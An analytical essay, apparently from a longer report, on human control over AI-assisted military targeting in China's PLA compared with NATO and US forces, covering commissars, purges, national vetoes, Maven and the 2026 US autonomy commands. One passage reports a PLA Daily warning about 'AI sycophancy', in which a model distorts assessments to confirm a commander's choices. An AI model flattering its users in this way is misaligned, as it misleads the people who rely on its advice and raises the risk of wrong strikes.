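Yuhan Lim defends shared command against the common complaint that it is slow, arguing that most military decisions are not urgent and that disagreement can expose one person's errors. Lim adds that Western commanders already accept limits from lawyers and foreign policy advisers. The comparison is limited, because a military lawyer argues from published law and does not usually help judge whether the commander is politically reliable. Lim also acknowledges the danger that one of the two may go along with the other despite private doubts to preserve harmony. Skitka's study gives reason to take this danger seriously, because two-person crews who shared a display followed about as many wrong instructions as people working alone.

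Urgent strikes may go ahead without a second signature from the commissar. According to the history site *The Common Program of the People's Republic of China 1949-1954*, commissars traditionally had the right to countersign every order, but officers in the Korean War often disregarded it, especially in companies, where the pressure of battle was greatest. The emergency rule lets commanders lawfully do much the same. Since AI targeting is most attractive when time is short, the commissar would probably have little influence over many of the strikes in which software matters most. The second signature is mainly a check on loyalty, though it may also influence which targets a unit plans to attack if the committee has time to meet.

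### The PLA's complaints about its own officers

Chinese leaders have criticised their officers in unusually blunt slogans. The "two inabilities" are that the force is not yet good enough at fighting a modern war and that its officers are not yet good enough at commanding one. The "five incapables", which Kania (2025) traces to 2015 in *Command Confrontation*, are that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected.

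Decision-support software could help with several of these, since it can assemble a picture of the battlefield and propose where to send troops. It is least likely to help with the unexpected, because it learns from past cases. A commander who cannot deal with the unexpected is also poorly equipped to notice when the software has gone wrong.

The slogans may exaggerate, since leaders use them to demand harder training. Kania notes that the PLA responded by holding realistic exercises against specialised opposing forces and trying to improve decision-making at lower levels. PLA commentators still write that the army has not "fully resolved" the five incapables, but Kania warns against dismissing a decade of progress.

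American officers who study the PLA tend to blame its command culture as much as its training. One paper summarised by CASI describes a PLA leader who lost contact with headquarters during an exercise, achieved the objective by unscripted means and was reprimanded for deviating from instructions. According to another paper in the collection, junior officers who act without authority when communications fail face penalties. Most of these are student papers by officers of a rival force, and several make similar claims, so together they are weaker evidence than a dozen independent accounts would be. Still, an officer who heard about that reprimand would probably follow the plan next time, even if software had drafted it.

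Non-commissioned officers (NCOs), the sergeants and specialists between officers and ordinary soldiers, have even less room to object. Small Wars Journal's *The Limits of China's NCO Corps and Future Warfare* (2026), by a US Army sergeant major, describes a corps that has become much better at running radars, missiles and computer networks without gaining much authority over tactical decisions. A paper in CASI's collection adds that not all NCOs are party members, which weakens officers' trust in them. An NCO at a sensor screen might be the first to see that a label is wrong, but would need an officer to listen before that could stop a strike.

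PLA writers discuss giving front-line commanders more freedom. Tang, in *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal*, examines two articles from February 2025 and June 2026 in *PLA Daily*, the army's official newspaper. Under their proposals, higher headquarters would set objectives and requirements in broad terms, units would choose their own tactics, and regulations would define each commander's authority to make decisions on the spot. This resembles mission command, but within limits that headquarters would write down beforehand. Tang had expected the recent purges of senior officers to push the discussion towards tighter control, and found that they had not. But the articles mostly describe what the PLA needs, and he sees no clear progress so far.

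The PLA may have delegated more authority in air defence. According to a 2024 thesis in CASI's list, it has authorised commanders of surface-to-air missile batteries to engage targets without waiting for a divisional commander's order. If so, a highly centralised army has delegated a decision to fire that the US Air Force took away from Patriot crews in 2003. The thesis predicts that the batteries will act more independently but also more impulsively.

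### What *PLA Daily* prints about commanders and AI

Chinese official writing on AI usually leaves the final decision to a person. In January 2025, The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) reported the preferred formula as "humans plan and AI executes". It described machines analysing data and suggesting actions, while commanders made the final decisions. Taken literally, however, the formula would also let a commander plan an operation and then leave a machine to choose and attack the individual targets.

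In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Jaehwan Lim (2026), a political scientist in Tokyo, measured how often this reassurance appears. Lim searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles published between January 2018 and June 2026, of which about 57,000 dealt with AI, command or party control. The table gives Lim's counts and the ratios calculated from them.

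| Articles that | 2018 | 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| mention AI or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 |
| give a human commander final authority over AI-enabled operations | 45 | 153 | 3.4 |
| link AI to the quality or handling of its data | 9 | 77 | 8.6 |

The reassurance has grown somewhat faster than coverage of AI, rising from 4.7 to 6.1 per cent of the articles that mention AI. But the number of articles linking AI to command also roughly tripled, so most of the rise in reassurances comes from *PLA Daily* printing more about AI in command. Only a little comes from writers repeating the reassurance more often when they discuss the subject.

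Lim searched the full text for Chinese phrases such as "the commander decides" and "humans bear final responsibility". Articles containing "human-in-the-loop" also counted, although that phrase is a weak assurance of human control. Nobody read and classified the articles individually, so an article that quoted one of these phrases to question it could have been counted. Lim presents the results as a count of how often the newspaper uses certain language.

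The counts are good evidence of the official line, because *PLA Daily* is the newspaper of the Central Military Commission and, as Lim notes, nothing appears in it without authorisation. Its readers are mainly serving personnel, according to the translator of one of its articles, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*. The counts cannot show what officers think or what they do when they use AI. The articles may still matter in practice, because a captain who wants to reject a program's advice can cite 153 of them from a single year.

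The line is less uniform than Lim suggests. Iida, in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, describes an April 2019 *PLA Daily* article by three researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science. They wanted AI systems to have command authority in tactical air defence, missile defence and network defence, where people react too slowly. Humans would take direct command when an action was politically sensitive or the situation complex. At the next level up, AI could take over part of the planning and target selection. It would remain an assistant only in strategic decisions, such as when to start or end the fighting. Another author wrote in the same newspaper that year about future decisions made entirely without people. Lim counted the articles that reserve authority for humans but did not publish a count of those that would give some of it to AI.

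The 2019 proposal would give machines command authority in the same area where the PLA has reportedly delegated firing decisions to battery commanders, in both cases because time is short. Kania found that PLA writers were more pragmatic about human control than those in the American and NATO debate, and looked for whatever arrangement would give an advantage in battle.

### The purges and honest reporting

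In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, chief of the Joint Staff Department. Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026) lists three other commission members who had already fallen from power, the first in October 2023. China formally removed Zhang and Liu from the state commission on 28 August, which left two active members out of seven, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The two are Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field.

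Jaehwan Lim wrote in August that the party's Central Committee could refill the commission in a single meeting. The committee met in late October and promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, the party's top leadership body. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) still described him as the only general left on the commission.

The vacancies extend further down. By August, newly promoted full generals had taken over key commands, but acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to fill many other senior posts, according to CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026). Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of key leadership positions have a permanent holder. An acting commander who hopes for confirmation has a reason not to question a target that superiors want to strike.

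Lim sees a contradiction in an army that calls experienced commanders irreplaceable while it removes them. The articles he counted support only part of this, because they say that a human commander must decide, and a loyal but inexperienced replacement meets that requirement. Xi can therefore remove experienced commanders without departing from the official line on AI, even though doing so weakens the judgement on which that line depends.

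His argument about data is stronger. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear may overstate their units' readiness. Planning software that learns from those reports will then recommend operations the units cannot carry out. If a battalion has 60 per cent of its vehicles in working order and three successive headquarters each add five percentage points before passing on the report, the software receives a figure of 75 per cent and cannot detect the additions from that figure alone.

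The leadership knows that officers falsify reports. In late 2025 the Central Military Commission introduced disciplinary rules that condemn "false war-preparedness" and made-up training results. The Chinese term for data fabrication appeared in *PLA Daily* six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. Separately, some 340 articles since 2018 discuss the quality of data for AI, including the danger that skewed training data could lead a model to direct fire at secondary targets.

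Lim searched roughly 57,000 articles and found none in which the writer said that officers' fear of reporting honestly could corrupt the data used by military AI. He tried several combinations of search terms, which turned up discussions of civilian statistical fraud, enemy manipulation and technical flaws in datasets. These searches could miss a veiled remark, but it is unlikely that all of them would miss an open discussion.

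Chinese officers may be silent because they see the problem but cannot publish anything about it without blaming Xi's own campaign, or because they have not made the connection. Lim does not claim to know which is true. He argues that even if officers do see the problem, their silence is harmful, since an army cannot openly debate or train against a problem it is not allowed to mention. That goes a little too far, because officers may discuss it in classified journals or closed meetings.

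Lim expects false reports to do the most damage in software that uses readiness assessments, logistics data and personnel records. A program that finds ships in satellite images does not need such data. The purges may therefore do less harm to the information used to approve a single strike than Lim's broader argument implies. The risk returns after the attack, when people report what they hit. If a unit wrongly reports that it destroyed a depot, the claim enters the records, and the software may drop the depot from its next target list.

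Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that *PLA Daily* warned in June 2026 of "AI sycophancy", the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. The newspaper said a sycophantic model could validate choices a commander had already made by distorting assessments and ignoring alternatives, making miscalculation and collateral damage more likely. It attributed the problem to the way developers train models with human feedback.

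The remedy would be a staff member who challenges both the commander and the model. If a general says that the drones must be stored in a particular warehouse, a sycophantic model will generate reasons to support that view, and a frightened staff may do the same. The general would then have two apparent confirmations that both came from the general's own opinion.

### Does China want AI to replace officers it distrusts?

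For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and read a large subset closely. Some were for systems to forecast political events from news and social media, or to help operational commanders plan a response to them. Most of the targeting requests concerned finding, identifying and tracking objects. One was for a system to control more than 80 airborne craft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

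In *China's AI Arsenal*, a *Foreign Affairs* article, the same researchers offer an explanation for part of this demand (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul 2026). They write that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command, and that the PLA "may be tempted" to use decision-support systems as alternatives to a weak and inexperienced officer corps. They fear that relying heavily on computer-generated analysis could lead the PLA to misread military and diplomatic signals.

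The tenders are strong evidence that the PLA is interested in such systems but weak evidence of why. The United States buys similar software, and few people take this as a sign that the Pentagon distrusts its officers. The case that distrust is the motive rests mostly on other material, such as the five incapables. The procurement study is more cautious in its conclusions, where it says that the PLA "may be particularly interested" in such systems for this reason. The tenders also predate the 2026 purges, so they cannot be a response to them.

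Bresnick and colleagues contrast the PLA with the American military, whose rules require "appropriate levels of human judgment", but those rules do not cover software that only recommends targets.

Jaehwan Lim objects that *PLA Daily* gives almost no support to replacing commanders, but the two findings are compatible. An officer who approves whatever the software proposes has replaced his own judgement with the machine's, and his approval still satisfies every article that reserves the final decision for a human. Official language therefore can't show whether officers are doing this.

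The argument also fails to separate distrust of officers' skill from distrust of their loyalty. Leaders who doubt their officers' skill might give a brigade commander software that drafts options, and the commander could still choose among them. If they doubted officers' loyalty instead, they would want software that lets headquarters watch or bypass the commander. Nouwens (2025) raises this second possibility in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, suggesting that leaders could turn to AI-enabled command if corruption in the high ranks continues.

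Some of the tools requested in the tenders could serve that purpose. Probasco and colleagues found requests for tools to screen the online activity of thousands of people and to score users by the risky websites they had registered on. It was often unclear whether these people were PLA personnel, other Chinese citizens or foreign spies. If they were officers, the PLA would be buying AI to monitor its commanders as well as to advise them.

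Centralisation could also slow the adoption of AI. CEPA's *China Bets Big on Military AI* suggests that the PLA's centralised decision-making may limit its ability to use decision-support systems. A brigade gains little from software that generates options in seconds if its standing committee needs two hours to choose one. Leaders could respond by delegating the choice, as they reportedly have in air defence, or by moving it to a headquarters where a few trusted people receive the software's output directly.

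Nobody can yet tell which of these is happening. The requests were unclassified, many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and some probably produced nothing usable. Probasco and colleagues say that the documents do not show which systems the PLA adopted. The requests have since disappeared from the internet, and Probasco and colleagues withhold references to individual documents, so other researchers cannot easily check their reading. Nouwens likewise concludes that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI.

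Public reports of Chinese experiments fill little of this gap. Kania describes a family of decision-support systems called War Skull, which the National University of Defense Technology developed and tested in wargames. Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* describes a "virtual commander" at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College. Its designers modelled it on human commanders, including their flaws, and gave it supreme command in simulated battles involving all branches of the PLA. They confined it to the laboratory because China forbids AI to lead its armed forces.

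These games can show how well software plays, but they show little about human control because the virtual commander had no human superior in the game who might have overruled it. A useful test of an AI staff assistant would give officers some bad recommendations, with a commissar present for half of the officers.

### The five tests applied to the PLA

Freedom to refuse probably suffers most under the PLA's arrangement, because the purges, the acting appointments and the commissar's influence on a commander's career all make disagreement more dangerous. The danger also depends on where the recommendation comes from. A commander who rejects advice from the brigade's own software is doing what *PLA Daily* recommends, but if headquarters generates a target with the same software and sends it down as an order, rejecting it is disobedience. The more closely AI ties units to the centre, the more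 often rejecting its output will mean disobeying a superior.

The PLA is investing heavily in combining data from satellites, drones and other sensors, which could give an approver better evidence about a target. But fear makes human reports less reliable, and a commissar who reads the same file as the commander adds no new evidence. The people at the top are worst affected, because they depend most on reports from below and have the most power to punish people for unwelcome ones.

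The PLA itself says its commanders are not competent enough. The purges removed the last two top officers with substantial operational experience, while better exercises may be improving officers several ranks below them. If so, there is a case for leaving more strike decisions to those lower-ranking officers, though the leadership would have to trust them.

Collective command allows time for discussion when a strike can wait. The standing committee has to meet to agree on a list of targets, which gives its members a chance to discuss it, and the commander cannot skip the meeting to save time. In an urgent case, the commander decides alone, with as little time as an American counterpart and perhaps less practice at doing so.

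The PLA's rules are also fairly strong on formal answerability. A human commander is responsible for the decision and has to justify an emergency order afterwards. But when a standing committee has approved a plan, five or six people share responsibility, and each can blame the others. They answer to the party, where Xi has the final say and no officer can hold him to account. The party may punish them more severely for a strike that disobeyed orders than for one that followed orders and hit the workshop.

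Outsiders cannot see how often PLA officers reject a recommendation, whether standing committees debate targets or merely endorse them, or what happens to a commissar who objects. Even the official record has become harder to access. Tang notes that in May 2026 *PLA Daily* changed its website so that general readers can open only pages from 2026. Researchers who want to check Lim's counts for earlier years will need copies saved before the change.

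## NATO and the United States: delegation on paper and in practice

NATO's written doctrine leaves subordinates much more room to decide than the PLA's rules do. AJP-01, the alliance's senior doctrine publication, adopts mission command as NATO's philosophy of command. Under it, commanders should state the purpose and limits of an operation and give subordinates the resources to carry it out. But NATO's 32 members supply nearly all of its forces, and each government decides how much control to hand over and what it will still forbid.

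### What the AI principles ask of people

In October 2021 allied defence ministers adopted NATO's first AI strategy, which set out six principles of responsible use. The revised strategy of 2024 kept these principles. Members commit to AI that is lawful, accountable, explainable, reliable and governable, and to reducing bias. The accountability principle calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, wording nearly identical to that of the Pentagon's 2020 principles. Governability means people can detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that does not behave as intended.

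Unlike Directive 3000.09, these principles cover software that only recommends targets. But they set no minimum time for an approver to review a file, and they do not say whether the appropriate judgment is a captain's or a general's. An officer who approves a target every 45 seconds under his own name meets the requirement for clear responsibility. The explainability principle would help him more, because it gives him grounds to ask where a label came from. NATO's Data and AI Review Board advises on applying the principles but does not review strikes, so each member has to enforce the principles in its own forces.

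### What a government hands over

NATO distinguishes several grades of command. Full command, which covers every aspect of operations and administration, always stays with the nation that provides the forces. Governments usually transfer operational control, which lets an allied commander direct a unit for specific missions or tasks, normally within limits of function, time or place. The commander may not use parts of the unit separately and has no authority over its officers' promotions.

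That last limit makes it easier to refuse. A Dutch major who turns down an American general's target may spoil a working relationship, but the Dutch armed forces decide the major's next posting. If they have told the major to refuse such targets, refusing is the safe career choice.

A national caveat is a limit that a state places on how an allied commander may use its forces. In the river town, one member might let its aircraft hit lorries on an open road but not a building next to a workplace, such as the warehouse. The commander would then need another country's aircraft to strike the warehouse.

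The political scientists David Auerswald and Stephen Saideman compared such limits in *NATO in Afghanistan* (2014), drawing largely on interviews with officers and officials. Some governments kept their troops in one region, some ruled out offensive operations, and some made commanders telephone home before acting. Besides imposing caveats, governments controlled their contingents by choosing a cautious commander, withholding equipment or demanding frequent reports.

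Auerswald and Saideman found that coalition governments tended to impose tighter limits than presidents or single-party governments, because coalition partners had to bargain over the mission and the most reluctant partner could hold out for restrictions. Where one leader controlled the forces, that leader's outlook mattered more. Canadian commanders at first had to consult Ottawa before riskier operations. After General Rick Hillier became chief of the defence staff in 2005, they had much more discretion, although Canada's political institutions had not changed.

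This research provides strong evidence of what governments allowed but much weaker evidence of whether caveats prevented wrong strikes, which was not its subject. It shows that the same unit can be decentralised in one chain of command and centralised in another. For example, an allied general might give a contingent commander wide freedom while the commander's own minister allows him very little.

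Tight national limits also do not guarantee careful strikes. Germany had some of the better-known caveats in Afghanistan, yet on 4 September 2009 Colonel Georg Klein, who commanded the German base at Kunduz, called in two American jets against fuel tankers stolen by the Taliban and stuck on a sandbar. To get the jets, the Germans had falsely reported that troops were in contact with the enemy. Klein had video from the aircraft and one Afghan informant, who said by telephone that everyone there was an insurgent. The pilots rightly had doubts. They asked questions and suggested flying low over the crowd first to scatter it, but Klein refused and they dropped the bombs. The highest estimate of the dead is 142, and many were villagers who had come to collect fuel.

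### Vetoes in two air campaigns

NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo lasted 78 days. Allied governments agreed on broad categories of target, and the larger members also reviewed sensitive targets one by one. President Jacques Chirac later took credit for the bridges still standing in Belgrade. Lieutenant General Michael Short, the American who ran the air campaign, complained that these reviews kept him from fighting it properly.

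The campaign also shows how commanders' demand for more targets can affect target review. According to the airpower analyst Benjamin Lambeth, the list grew from 169 targets on the eve of the war to more than 976 by the end. General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander, had pressed for 2,000, a number many of his subordinates thought arbitrary. This happened without AI, but a commander who sets a quota creates pressure to nominate weaker targets whether people or AI systems search for them.

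The United States kept its stealth aircraft and cruise missiles on a separate tasking order that it did not share with its allies. One of those stealth bombers hit the Chinese embassy. Probably no allied officer was able to check the target beforehand, though one might not have spotted the mistake on the map anyway.

By the Libyan campaign of 2011, the national veto was an established procedure. Each country that contributed aircraft kept an officer at the air operations centre in Poggio Renatico, Italy, who checked its aircraft's tasks against its national rules. This officer, the "red card holder", could refuse a target, and the allied commander could not overrule the refusal. Eight NATO members bombed ground targets. The Dutch flew patrols but dropped no bombs, and Danish and Norwegian officers reportedly refused some targets.

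The red card gives its holder more freedom to refuse than any other arrangement described so far. Like a Chinese commissar, the holder brings political concerns into a military decision and may know little about whether the target is labeled correctly. But the holder does not report on the allied commander's loyalty, and the commander cannot end the holder's career.

The weakness of a national refusal is that it withholds one country's aircraft but leaves the target on the list. Suppose the air commander offers a wrong target to three countries in turn, and each country's officer independently has a 50 per cent chance of refusing it. All three would refuse only 12.5 per cent of the time. Refusals would protect better if officers passed on their reasons. The next officer learns very little from "Denmark declined", but hearing that "Denmark's photograph from Tuesday shows children in the yard"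 might lead every country to refuse.

### Whether the veto survives faster nominations

NATO counted about 5,900 military targets hit in Libya over seven months, roughly 27 a day. Divided equally among eight countries, that is three or four a day for each red card holder. Some were vehicles that crews spotted while flying and had to decide on quickly, but for planned targets the red card holders had time to telephone their capitals.

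If software raised the total to 1,000 a day, each country would receive 125. A red card desk staffed around the clock would have about eleven and a half minutes for each. If half of them arrived within four hours, it would have less than four minutes for each, which is too fast for any minister to consider individual cases.

The veto would remain in law. Its design has an advantage because a country's aircraft do not attack until its officer agrees, so an officer who falls behind delays strikes instead of letting them proceed unreviewed. But allies waiting for those aircraft would press the government to work faster, and the easiest way to do that is to approve whole categories of targets in advance. The officer would then check only whether a target belonged to an approved category.

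Software could also check targets against a country's caveats. The country could enter them as rules, such as no buildings within 100 metres of a school, and the system would not offer its aircraft any target that broke them. This would be faster and more consistent than relying on a tired officer, but it would depend entirely on the database. If the record still described a school as part of a military base, the filter would pass it, and nobody would have a reason to call an analyst.

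Limited access to data is a separate difficulty for the officer. Probasco describes how Maven restricts data and changes its display according to a user's role and security clearance. This helped NATO members take part in a 2023 exercise, because the Americans could share a common picture without sharing all the data behind it. An allied officer might therefore see a label and coordinates while an American colleague sees the intercepted call that produced them. The allied officer can still refuse, but has less information on which to base that decision, and allies seldom like to refuse without giving a reason.

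The red card would probably stay effective longest as a way to keep a country out of types of attack its voters would not accept. It would weaken quickly as a check on whether the software has identified a particular building correctly, unless countries sent more officers and the United States showed them more of its evidence.

### How far allied armies practise mission command

Studies of allied armies mostly find less delegation than the manuals describe. Eitan Shamir compared the American, British and Israeli armies in *Transforming Command* (2011) and found a gap between doctrine and practice in all three. Ad Vogelaar and Eric-Hans Kramer studied Dutch peace operations in the Balkans and found that commanders often had less autonomy than the principle of mission command calls for. Anthony King argues in *Command* (2019) that generals running divisions now share decisions with deputies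 and staffs, and bind subordinates into a common plan much more tightly than classic mission command would.

Most of this work relies on interviews, and officers may remember interference more vividly than days without it. A 2002 study by Leonard Wong of the US Army War College provides a figure that anyone can check. Wong added up the training that higher headquarters required American company commanders to complete in a year and found that it took 297 days, when only 256 were available.

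A captain on that schedule could decide only what to skip. In *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), Wong and Stephen Gerras described officers who routinely certified that they had met requirements when they had not. False reporting to superiors therefore occurs in the US military as well as the PLA, although an American officer who admits a shortfall has less to fear. Planning software trained on those certifications would have some of the same problems.

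Drones and video links gave senior officers a new way to intervene in tactical decisions. In *Wired for War* (2009), P. W. Singer describes a four-star general who spent two hours watching video of a compound, ordered the strike himself and then chose the size of the bomb. A battalion commander in Iraq told Singer that five generals had tried to tell him where to put his units during a battle.

Some younger American officers expect AI to make this worse. Air University's *Mission Command* summarises a set of their papers. Salvatore Corrado argues that senior leaders who watch live data feel compelled to step in when a subordinate departs slightly from what they expected, and that subordinates then lose the habit of deciding. Stephanie Albanese warns that if every level receives the same data at once, commanders may see little need for mission command. Brough McDonald is more optimistic, arguing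 that a shared picture can let subordinates act more independently because they no longer need to ask what is going on elsewhere. These are students' arguments, and none of the summaries includes data on how often generals intervene.

A general's intervention does not always reduce human control. On 21 February 2010, a drone crew in Nevada followed three vehicles in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, that they took for a Taliban convoy. Analysts in Florida watching the same video reported children. The crew doubted it, and the ground commander heard about "adolescents" instead. Helicopters attacked, and American investigators concluded that as many as 23 civilians had died. They faulted the crew's reporting and the command posts that should have analysed it. A senior officer who had intervened and asked the analysts directly might have saved those people.

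*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) proposes a way to protect subordinates from interference and overload. Front-line units would send large amounts of data upward, and AI would send back only what each level needs. In the article's opening scene, a Ukrainian captain sees a clean display with one alert about a suspected armoured column, and requests a strike without looking at the full feeds. Matei and Reed present this as modern mission command.

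The captain makes the decision, but if the software has mistaken tractors for armour, his simplified display has left out details that might have revealed the error. Matei and Reed acknowledge the temptation to micromanage and the danger of trusting AI too much, and they want careful integration. Their design would be safer if the captain could open the raw video behind an alert whenever he had doubts and time to check. Without that access, the force has delegated the decision to him without giving him the information he needs to check the software.

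### Twenty people instead of 2,000

NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. The purchase took six months and was one of the fastest in NATO's history. By then, the US 18th Airborne Corps had spent several years developing the system through Scarlet Dragon, exercises that begin with simulations and end with live rounds fired at practice targets.

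The corps's best-known result is that about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco states this without a footnote, a count of targets or a definition of performance. Her team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The comparison most likely came from people who had helped to build the system, who knew it well but also had reason to be proud of it.

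The figure of 2,000 also looks doubtful. The whole air operations centre that ran the 2003 air war had roughly that many staff, and most of them planned tanker flights, managed airspace or wrote the daily schedule. Only a small cell dealt with urgent targets. The figure of 20 excludes the people elsewhere who made that team's work possible. Probasco counts at least 21 software and AI companies involved in developing Maven, and her interviews suggested there may have been as many as 70.

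The tasks differed as well. In about a month of fighting in 2003, the US Air Force recorded attacks on 156 time-sensitive targets and 686 other targets that came up at short notice. Those were real attacks on an enemy who was trying to hide, whereas the corps worked in exercises. Its commander, General Michael Kurilla, judged progress by the efficiency of targeting, which encouraged developers to improve speed. No published figure shows how many wrong nominations the 20 people let through compared with the 2003 cell.

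Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that people in the corps correctly identified a tank about 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Newer algorithms have probably improved on Maven's rates. One targeting officer told her that he could approve 80 targets an hour with the system and 30 without it, which cut his time for each from two minutes to 45 seconds. This is a large gain, though far less than a hundredfold.

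CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* similarly claims that the first day's total in the strikes on Iran was ten times what was possible before Maven. That implies a previous limit of about 100 targets a day. The old limit for a prepared opening attack was surely higher, since American forces fired around 500 cruise missiles and flew hundreds of bombing sorties on one day in March 2003. A tenfold increase may be right for targets that staffs find and process from scratch.

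Even after these discounts, far fewer people now handle each target, and some of those no longer involved used to catch mistakes. Suppose eight people once handled a file on its way to the commander, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of noticing a wrong label. At least one of them would notice it 57 per cent of the time. With only two people, that falls to 19 per cent. To match the eight, each of the two would have to notice about 34 per cent of wrong labels while handling more files.

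The real loss may be smaller. Skitka's two-person crews did no better than people working alone, so eight people who all trusted the same first report would not have been eight independent checks. Large staffs also have a fault of their own. In one of the Air University papers, Esther Yoon describes how centralised operations centres spread responsibility so widely that individuals avoid risk and nobody acts. Responsibility is clearer in a cell of 20, where everyone knows who approved the warehouse.

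Software can replace checking more easily than it can replace dissent. Image software is meant to take over the work of the analysts in Florida who reported children in Uruzgan. It can label a child, but if the drone crew disagrees, it will not call the commander to contest the crew's view. Dash Dalrymple, in another paper in the same collection, argues that handing decisions to AI also removes subordinates who could refuse an unethical order. A smaller staff also has less spare capacity. If one of two analysts doubts a target and takes an hour to check it, half the cell's analysis stops.

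The corps kept one useful channel for complaints. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, they told the developers, who improved it within the regular 90-day cycle. This process can fix the next version of an algorithm, but it can't correct an error about a target already on the screen.

In 2026, US forces nearly intercepted a Chinese vessel after an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly identified its cargo as material for a nuclear weapons programme, according to TechSpot's *Pentagon unveils AutoWarCom, a new four-star command* (2026). Officials found the error when they looked at the report more closely, but by then aircraft were in the air and personnel were preparing to board. A strike that takes ten minutes may not leave time for such a check.

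A force could restore some cross-checking with few extra staff. A second group could identify each target from the raw evidence before seeing Maven's label. If 20 people can do the work of 2,000, adding another 20 for this check would still leave the staff at 2 per cent of its former size. Commanders might not accept the delay it would cause.

### What the American changes of 2026 centralise

Several American decisions in 2026 moved authority over military AI. Officials described some as centralising it and others as delegating it to the front line, but these decisions concerned different kinds of authority. A government can centralise the buying of drones while letting captains choose targets, or do the reverse.

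The presidential order of 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), mostly concerns how fast agencies adopt AI and on what terms they buy it. Agencies must update procurement so they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers, and must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. An agency head may grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to two of the president's assistants. According to CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, the order also revoked some Biden administration restrictions.

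One clause bars any company from having the ability to block, disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. This removes a possible veto from outside the chain of command. A supplier's limits on use work somewhat like a national caveat, because someone the commander cannot punish has ruled out certain actions. The case for the clause is strong when troops might lose a system in the middle of a battle. But under the clause, a company that discovers a dangerous fault cannot switch the system off itself and has to persuade the government to act.

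The order gives the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 so that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and requires an annual review. It also calls for a training curriculum on AI's capabilities and limits. It does not move strike approval to the White House or delegate it to lower ranks.

The order says less about human control than its language of accountability suggests, though a classified annex may say more. Commanders remain accountable "at every level of command", but for obligations that concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. The passage does not mention mistaken strikes abroad. The order uses "human oversight" once, in a complaint that America's competitors neglect it. It does require controllability, which means being able to monitor and correct a system.

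Other changes centralized procurement. CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) reports that by early April the Pentagon had decided to make Maven a formal program of record, which gives it an established place in the budget. In July, defence secretary Pete Hegseth created a drone office that took authority from the services in order to field weapons faster, according to *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (Scanlon, 2026). An Army memo of 1 October set up a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and called for a single acquisition executive for autonomy, according to *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* (Demarest, 2026). The executive's priorities for the year include autonomous fires and targeting.

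The largest change, an Autonomous Warfare Command, is still only planned. Hegseth announced on 30 September that a four-star officer would lead it, with "service-like authorities" to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Owen West, the director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, lead Project Agincourt, the team that will prepare the command. Each service will also set up a component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

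Hegseth promised to move decisions and dollars closer to front-line units. These are decisions about what to buy, although the promise resembles mission command. *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes a letter in which West and Strasiser propose to move procurement decisions to front-line troops and to measure success by how quickly a problem in the field gets a working solution that can be produced at scale. A company that needs drones able to fly through jamming might get them in weeks, but its captain would have no more authority to bomb a target than before.

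A memo of 30 November set the timetable, as reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026):

- By 4 December 2026, Project Agincourt sends guidance to the joint force and directs the services on career fields for robotics.
- By 31 December, it confers with Congress on the proposed acquisition and service-like authorities.
- By 7 January 2027, the Pentagon sends the president its choice of commander.
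- By 1 October 2027, the command reaches initial operational capability.

A new unified combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. If Congress does not grant it, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo, so parts of the plan could still go ahead.

| Change in 2026 | Buying | Doctrine and training | Strike decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
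| June presidential order | White House sets terms for suppliers, agencies still buy | Pentagon must revise its weapons directive and train staff | No transfer |
| Maven as a program of record | More centralised | One system encourages common procedures | No transfer |
| July drone office | Moves from the services to one office | Little direct effect | No transfer |
| Army command and acquisition executive | More centralised within the Army | New command designs autonomous units | No transfer |
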